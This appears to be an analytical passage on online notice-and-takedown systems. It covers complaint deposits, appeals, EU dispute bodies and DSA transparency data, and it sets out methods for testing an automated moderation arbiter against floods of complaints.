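A fee works without detecting dishonest complaints because everyone pays it, but it deters honest and dishonest complainants equally. A deposit, refunded if the complaint succeeds, costs dishonest complainants more, provided somebody checks the complaints. If the checks are right nine times in ten, a €20 deposit costs an honest complainant €2 on average and a dishonest one €18, while a €20 fee costs each of them €20. If the platform grants every complaint without checking, it returns every deposit, and dishonest complainants lose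 nothing.

Small deposits also do little against complaints that are worth a lot. The German agency that charges €449 per deleted review breaks even if one complaint in 22 succeeds, assuming €20 of staff time for each. If it also lost a €20 deposit on every failed complaint, it would need about one in 12 to succeed, which it could easily achieve if a bare denial were enough.

A deposit most hurts people with little money or many complaints. A woman whose intimate picture is on 40 sites would have to find €800 at once, and getting most of it back later wouldn't help her that week. Giving everyone 20 free complaints a year would still leave her paying for the other 20. Exempting certain kinds of harm, such as intimate images, threats and material involving children, is safer. A competitor couldn't easily exploit that exemption to attack a restaurant review, because anybody can see that the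 review contains no intimate image. A platform could also limit deposits to firms that complain for clients, since those firms have the money and send many complaints.

No large platform seems to charge for ordinary reports. In the EU, a fee would be hard to reconcile with the DSA's requirement that illegal content be easy to report. The nearest working model is the UDRP, a worldwide dispute policy under which a trademark owner pays a fee to start a case to take over somebody's domain name. Fiala and Husovec cite a 2002 study in which only 5 of 700 such cases went to court. That suggests the losers mostly accepted the results, though some may have been unable to afford a lawsuit.

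In Canada, copyright owners can send a notice for free but must pay to identify the person they accuse. When an owner tells an internet provider that a subscriber has shared a film illegally, the provider must forward the notice to the subscriber free of charge. The notice doesn't remove anything or reveal the subscriber's name, and an owner who wants the name needs a court order. In *Rogers Communications Inc. v. Voltage Pictures, LLC* (2018), film producers argued that the ban on fees also covered identifying a subscriber. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. It held that owners must pay the reasonable cost of identification, but that providers can't bill them for work the notice system already requires, such as keeping accurate records. The court sent the case back for a judge to set the amount.

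Rogers had asked for $100 an hour. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the producers were pursuing about 55,000 people, and such charges should discourage some frivolous claims. If identifying each subscriber took ten minutes, identifying all 55,000 would cost about $917,000, enough to make an owner choose its targets. Owners can still send weak notices for free, but the harm is limited to a worrying letter. A takedown system could copy this by letting a free complaint trigger a message to the poster, and asking for evidence or money only when the complainant wants removal. That would suit complaints about reviews better than complaints about intimate images.

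### Objecting with one click

Platforms could also make objecting as easy as complaining. In the earlier example of 100 genuine reviews that Google removed, 50 reviewers opened the message but only ten appealed. If objecting took one click, all 50 might do it.

People who post fake reviews can also click to object. Suppose 700 of 1,000 challenged reviews are genuine, and half of the genuine reviewers and 60 percent of the fake ones object. The arbiter then has 350 genuine objections and 180 false ones, and can learn almost nothing from a click about whether a review is genuine. A click should therefore oblige the business to supply more than a denial, such as its bookings for the day the reviewer gives, but it shouldn't settle the dispute. German courts would probably not accept this for reviews, because they expect the reviewer to produce evidence before the business has to.

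AI could help posters reply by asking them the questions that the arbiter needs answered. Most posters don't know that a booking email matters more than a well-argued letter, and a program that asked for the date, the order and any confirmation could assemble a usable reply in two minutes. A platform could also show the arbiter a poster's address without passing it to the complainant, though a counter-notice under US copyright law discloses it to them.

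Penalties work better when it is easier to object. If half of wronged posters contested instead of 5 percent, and 67 percent of them still won, q would rise to 33.5 percent and the penalty needed to deter the €200 fraud would fall from €5,740 to about €394.

### What an outside appeal did in the laboratory

The maze game tested an outside appeal body for takedowns, which Martin Husovec had proposed in 2016. The appeal body was meant to correct two problems that Fiala and Husovec call over-compliance (platforms remove too much) and under-assertion (posters defend too little). All the students played 15 rounds without the appeal, then 72 continued under the same rules and 76 played with the appeal. Partners swapped roles every five rounds. The instructions mentioned only players A and B, to keep opinions about censorship from affecting the results.

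When the platform player removed a poster's item, the poster kept 6 of 10 tokens by doing nothing. A poster who objected, was ignored and then appealed ended with 11 tokens after a win and minus 1 after a loss. Posters who expected the platform player to stand firm could therefore expect to gain from appealing only if they were at least 58 percent sure of winning. This threshold deterred most weak appeals. Posters appealed 90 of the 97 disputes they could have taken to the outside body and won 58 of the 90, or 64 percent.

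The appeal mainly shifted earnings from platform players to posters. Platform players' average fell from 9.44 to 8.22 tokens a round and posters' rose from 7.24 to 8.19, while the total hardly changed. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the comparison between the two groups suggests. The students who got the appeal were already right 70 percent of the time in their first 15 rounds, and the rise to 75 percent could be chance. The other group became less accurate as its platform players learned to err towards removal. The appeal seems to have prevented that decline more than it raised accuracy.

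The assumption that the outside body never errs has only a small effect on the results. If it had been wrong in one appeal in ten, nine of about 520 outcomes would have changed for the worse, and the share of correct outcomes would have fallen from 75 to about 73 percent, provided posters appealed as often. A bigger limit is that the game tested only one reason for silence, the expectation that the platform won't listen. It doesn't cover posters who are afraid or who think the post isn't worth the trouble. For such cases, Fiala and Husovec suggest letting people hand their disputes cheaply to charities. They also suggest calling the fee a deposit, since winners get it back, but they didn't test either idea.

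Paying the winner could also lead authors to expose more false complaints. Suppose a post is worth €10 to its author, and contesting its removal takes €15 of effort. With a 67 percent chance of winning, contesting is worth about €7 on average, so the author gives up. If a successful author also received €50 from the complainant's deposit, contesting would be worth about €40 on average, well above the €15 of effort. But some people might then post lawful material that looks unlawful, such as a licensed song with no mention of the licence, to collect the money.

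### Europe's dispute bodies

The DSA's dispute bodies follow the same design, except that users pay little or nothing even if they lose. Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, is free for users. It was set up with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board. From April 2025 to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes and could accept about half of them. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

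| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned in those |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get an account back | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| To get a post back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| To have somebody else's post removed | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The centre overturned 59 percent of the decisions it could examine. In another 7,378 cases, 72 percent of all its decisions, the user won by default because the platform hadn't sent the content. Including these default wins would raise the overturn rate to 88 percent. An earlier report's widely quoted figure of more than three-quarters also included default wins. According to the news report *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, YouTube at first sent nothing, saying that the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. It has since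 sent some content. The centre's decisions aren't binding, so a default win may change nothing for the user.

The EU's dispute bodies together overturned 52 percent of more than 1,800 platform decisions in the first half of 2025, according to Agence Europe. Neither this figure nor the 59 percent is the platforms' error rate, because people choose which decisions to dispute. If 5 percent of removals were wrong, half of all disputes would succeed if wronged users were about 20 times as likely to complain as users whose posts were rightly removed. If 30 percent were wrong, wronged users would need to be only about two and a half times as likely to complain.

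Free disputes help complainants as well as posters. Among the cases that Appeals Centre Europe could examine, it told platforms to remove content more than four times as often as it told them to restore it. Those decisions may be right, since much of the material was hate speech that broke the platforms' own rules. But making appeals free for both sides only partly closes the gap in their costs, and organised complainants may learn to use them sooner than individual posters. The centre also doesn't handle copyright, so it can't help a musician with a false claim on YouTube.

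### Who waits while the dispute runs

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The centre agreed, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. The appeal was free, but the picture was offline for about three months. A shop that earns €5 a day from a listing would lose €325 over 65 days offline, which is more than the sender of the false complaint gained in the earlier example.

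If a prompt objection kept the item up until the decision, the complainant would be the one harmed by the wait and would have a reason to send evidence quickly, but the poster would have a reason to delay. A pirate site that earns €10 a day from a film would make €650 during a 65-day wait and keep that money after losing. The penalty for a false objection would therefore have to exceed €650 to deter the site, even if the arbiter caught every one. Keeping items up is a reasonable rule for reviews, where waiting does little harm, but a poor one for a complete film or an intimate image.

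## How can an arbiter be tested for resistance to flooding?

Even if a platform merges complaints, scores senders and fixes its defaults in advance, a flood of complaints may still get through. The platform can test this by sending a flood to a copy of its own system. Researchers have tested human-run hosting companies in a similar way since 2003, by complaining about plainly lawful texts and checking whether the companies removed them.

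### Complaints about Mill and Multatuli

In 2003, Oxford researchers Ahlert, Marsden and Yung put part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) on two new websites, one with a British host and one with an American host. The essay was out of copyright, and the pages made that clear. The researchers then complained from a free email address on behalf of a fictitious John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British host removed the page within a day.

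According to *Study* (2004), a summary by the European digital rights group EDRi, the American host asked for a statement under penalty of perjury, as US copyright law requires, and the researchers stopped there. Someone willing to lie could have continued, so nobody knows whether the American host would have kept the page up. Erickson and Kretschmer later wrote that the material came down "in nearly all cases", but it came down in one of two cases.

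*The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) ran a larger version of this test on ten Dutch providers. The test page carried an 1871 text by Multatuli, a Dutch author who died in 1887, with the date at the top and a public-domain notice at the bottom. An invented legal adviser to an invented society complained from a Hotmail address. Seven providers took the page down, one of them within three hours. Another of the seven sent the complainant its customer's address, telephone number and year of birth without being asked.

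Only one of the other three providers showed any sign of having read the page. One refused because it couldn't verify a Hotmail sender, and one never answered the complaint. Three of the seven removals came only after a second complaint that added no evidence. In one case the provider had lost the first email, and in another it had apparently forgotten to remove the page. The third provider removed the page after a threat of legal action, so persistence seems to have worked as pressure only in that case.

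For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent deliberately defective notices to seven prominent online services in India, and six removed more than they should have. One notice named a single reader's comment on a news site, and the site deleted all 15 comments under the article. Another news site defended its own article on gambling but, in the same reply, said it had deleted eight readers' comments about legalising gambling, when Dara had named only one. This is collateral censorship within a single company. Dara adds that one of the six services may have bought its search results from another, so two of the removals may reflect a single decision.

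Samples this small show that such removals happen, but not how often. Even if Nas had picked the ten providers at random, seven removals would be compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 93 percent. Comparing two hosts in two countries can't separate the effect of the law from the habits of one company. None of the three studies included valid complaints, so a host that ignored every complaint would have had a perfect result.

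### The same complaint a thousand times

A test of an AI arbiter can be much larger, because each decision costs cents and testing on a copy of the system removes no real content. Suppose the testers start with 400 items whose legal status is settled, half of them lawful and half unlawful. They send one complaint about each item, then 20 copies of that complaint, then 1,000. Since the copies contain no new evidence, no decision should change.

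Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the testers also submit the single complaint again in a fresh run and use the result as a baseline. The figures below are invented.

| Run, compared with the first single complaint | Decisions that changed from keep to remove | Decisions that changed from remove to keep |
|---|---|---|
| One complaint again | 6 | 5 |
| 20 copies | 22 | 4 |
| 1,000 copies | 70 | 2 |

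Chance accounts for about six changes towards removal, so 20 copies caused the removal of about 16 items and 1,000 copies about 64. Some of those items may have been unlawful, but these changes still count against the arbiter, because it would have removed lawful items for the same reason.

The testers should then reword the 20 complaints and send them from 20 accounts, as a real flooder would. They should also check that the arbiter still responds to the number of complaints when it ought to matter, as when 20 customers each report a separate undelivered order.

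A thousand complaints also strain the systems around the model. Testers can add 20 genuine complaints, including one about an intimate image, to the same queue and measure how much longer those complaints wait than they would on a quiet day.

### Who complains and who replies

Next, the testers keep the item fixed and vary only the complaint's tone (polite, angry, frightened), claimed sender (a private person, a lawyer, a police officer) and legal reference (none, a real law that doesn't apply, an invented one). This gives 27 versions per item, or 2,700 decisions for 100 lawful items, which would cost less than $200 at 7 cents each. Emotional wording and false claims of majority support swayed some of the model judges described earlier, so decisions are likely to differ between versions.

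The key measure is the difference in removal rates between versions of a complaint. If the arbiter removes 8 percent of the lawful items after a polite note and 20 percent after an angry lawyer cites an invented law, a complainant can raise the removal rate by 12 percentage points by imitating the lawyer. A relevant citation can justify a different decision because it may point to a law that the arbiter missed, and the complainant's status matters where only certain people may complain, as with copyright.

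To measure the effect of hearing one side, the testers give the arbiter each complaint alone, then with a reply from the poster. Two kinds of reply are useful, a bare denial and one with evidence that can be checked. Suppose the arbiter removes 30 of the 200 lawful items without a reply, 28 after a bare denial and 8 after evidence. Then 22 of the 30 removals happened only because the poster sent no evidence. If one poster in ten sends evidence and the rest don't reply, the arbiter would remove about 14 percent of lawful items in practice, but a test in which every poster sent evidence would show 4 percent. Nas's invented customers were designed never to answer their providers, so the 70 percent removal rate applies to silent posters.

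The test also needs replies from the people who posted the unlawful items. If the arbiter keeps many of these items up after a bare denial, someone who posts a stolen film could avoid a takedown with one sentence.

### Four hundred removals that nobody contested

Test items are only as realistic as the people who choose them, so the platform should also check its real decisions. It draws 400 removals at random from those that nobody contested and has experts judge each one. If they find 60 wrong, the estimated error rate is 15 percent, with a margin at the usual 95 percent confidence of

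1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points either way. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of removals behind it. The same 400 would serve for the 1.6 million Google reviews removed in Germany, where an error rate of 15 percent would mean about 240,000 wrongful removals, give or take 56,000.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. If the 400 removals are spread evenly over ten languages, each has only 40, and its margin grows to about 11 points. A platform that wants to know whether it treats hobbyists worse than professionals should therefore draw a full sample from each group.

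Experts also make mistakes, and Sekwenz and colleagues note that even experts find it difficult to tell illegal content from content that is merely harmful. The more accurate the arbiter, the more these mistakes distort its measured error rate. Suppose the experts wrongly object to 5 percent of correct removals and overlook 10 percent of wrong ones. A true error rate of 15 percent would then be measured as about 18 percent, which is fairly close, but a true rate of 2 percent would be measured as nearly 7 percent.

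*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) suggests having at least two people judge each item, measuring how often they agree, and sending disagreements to a panel of specialists. It also helps to mix removed and kept items and hide the arbiter's decisions, so that the experts can't defer to them.

The experts won't be able to decide every case. If they find 60 of 400 removals wrong and can't decide another 40, the error rate is between 15 and 25 percent. For restaurant reviews, the undecided share could be much larger unless the experts also ask the reviewers for evidence.

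### Why rejected complaints need the same check

An arbiter that refuses every complaint makes no wrongful removals, so the platform also has to sample rejected complaints. The table uses the earlier example of 950 justified and 3,000 unjustified complaints to show why one sample isn't enough.

| Arbiter | Items removed | Wrong share of removals | Complaints rejected | Wrong share of rejections |
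|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants everything | 3,950 | 76% | 0 | – |
| Refuses everything | 0 | – | 3,950 | 24% |
| Right nine times in ten | 1,155 | 26% | 2,795 | 3.4% |

The 3.4 percent understates the problem, because it represents 95 posts, a tenth of all the unlawful ones, and some may be of a kind where a single mistake does great harm. The platform should therefore sample rejected complaints about threats and intimate images separately, because a few hundred cases drawn from all rejected complaints might include none of them.

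A platform that ran all these tests could publish the results in a short table:

- how many decisions changed at 20 and at 1,000 copies, next to the number that changed when the testers merely repeated a single complaint
- the gap in removals of lawful items between the most and the least effective version of a complaint
- removals of lawful items without a reply, after a denial and after evidence
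- the wrong share of sampled removals and of sampled rejections, with the sample sizes, margins and undecided cases
- the number of complaints received and the number of separate items they concerned

It should keep the wording of the most effective complaint to itself until it has fixed the weakness, because flooders would copy it.

### What European platforms publish now

The DSA already requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that since 2024 an implementing regulation has required these figures to be given as accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, with a description of the method. Precision is the share of removals that were right, and recall is the share of items that should be removed that the system did remove.

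The first reports on the new template cover the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures for eight large platforms, including these four.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
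| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Taken at face value, the figures for YouTube's automated moderation show that it misses almost everything it should remove but is still right 98.9 percent of the time, because most uploads are harmless. If 1.1 percent of uploads broke the rules, a program that removed nothing would also be right 98.9 percent of the time, so accuracy alone is nearly useless for judging moderation.

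Precision is the statistic closest to the check on uncontested removals, and YouTube's figure implies that about one automatic removal in seven was wrong. But precision, like a sender's record, will look high if the platform counts every uncontested removal as right. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that many platforms don't clearly explain how they compile their statistics. The statistics also don't measure how an arbiter behaves during a flood of complaints.

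The DSA Transparency Database, where platforms file their statements of reasons, holds far more detail, though no personal data, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes. Trujillo and colleagues downloaded 630 million of these records, covering half a year, from the eight platforms. The records don't link to the removed posts, so nobody can use them to check whether a removal was right. They cover only restrictions, so rejected complaints are missing. A record can show that a decision began with a notice, but not how many notices there were.

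Even simple counts disagree between the database and the platforms' own reports.

| Actions after ordinary users' notices, July to December 2025 | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X | none | 388,095 |

X files some records without specifying the type of notice, which may explain its missing entries. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms produce the two sets of figures through partly separate processes. A surge of complaints on Snapchat would look very large in one source and very small in the other. X also marks nearly all its database entries as decided without automation, although its reports mention automated tools. *Trading nuance for scale?* notes that researchers had noticed this inconsistency years earlier.

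*Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) found that the database falls short when measured against its three legal purposes: transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring the spread of illegal content. The database is still useful for spotting large differences, such as Germany's share of defamation removals.

Very large platforms must also assess their risks every year and pay for an independent audit. Sekwenz and colleagues read 19 of the resulting reports from 2023. Snapchat's was the clearest about sampling. It described daily random samples with a margin of error of plus or minus 5 percent, which takes fewer than 400 items. YouTube described random samples without giving their size, and Meta mentioned only "continuous testing". Snapchat's and YouTube's samples estimate how much rule-breaking material remains on the site. Platforms could use the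 same technique to sample lawful posts that were wrongly removed. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) calls for better auditing requirements so that regulators don't have to rely on the platforms' own claims.

### What outsiders can and can't test

An outsider who tests an arbiter by sending 20 complaints from 20 invented accounts is doing what a good arbiter should catch. Most large platforms forbid fake accounts, and under the DSA, platforms must suspend, after a warning, the processing of notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. In the United States, a false copyright notice can involve perjury, and the Oxford researchers stopped at that point. A thousand test complaints would also delay real ones.

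The choice of target also matters, because a test complaint can remove a stranger's material. The Oxford and Dutch researchers complained about pages they had put up themselves, and Bechtold and colleagues uploaded their Content ID test videos in private mode. Dara complained about strangers' comments and websites, some of which disappeared. He acknowledged that some institutions might consider the method unethical, but thought it necessary because so little was known about how the Indian rules worked.

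Outsiders who collect only public posts miss the removed ones, which matter most. Studies of Twitter found that about 2 percent of the posts in a collection became unavailable each month over the first year and a half, including posts deleted by the platform and by users. X ended free access for researchers in 2023. *Facts and Where to Find Them* (2020) attributed the lack of independent accuracy figures to outsiders having little reliable information about the specific items platforms removed.

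Article 40 of the DSA offers a way round this by letting researchers apply through a national regulator for a very large platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to protect the data. A team could ask for 400 randomly chosen removals and 400 rejected complaints, with names hidden. The platform may ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. Trujillo and colleagues report that researchers have faced substantial barriers to access in practice.

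Article 40 gives researchers access to data but no right to run experiments on the arbiter, so they could carry out the two sampling checks but would need the platform's cooperation for the repetition test. The European Commission has more power because, under Article 72, it can order a very large platform to give access to its databases and algorithms, and appoint outside experts to help.
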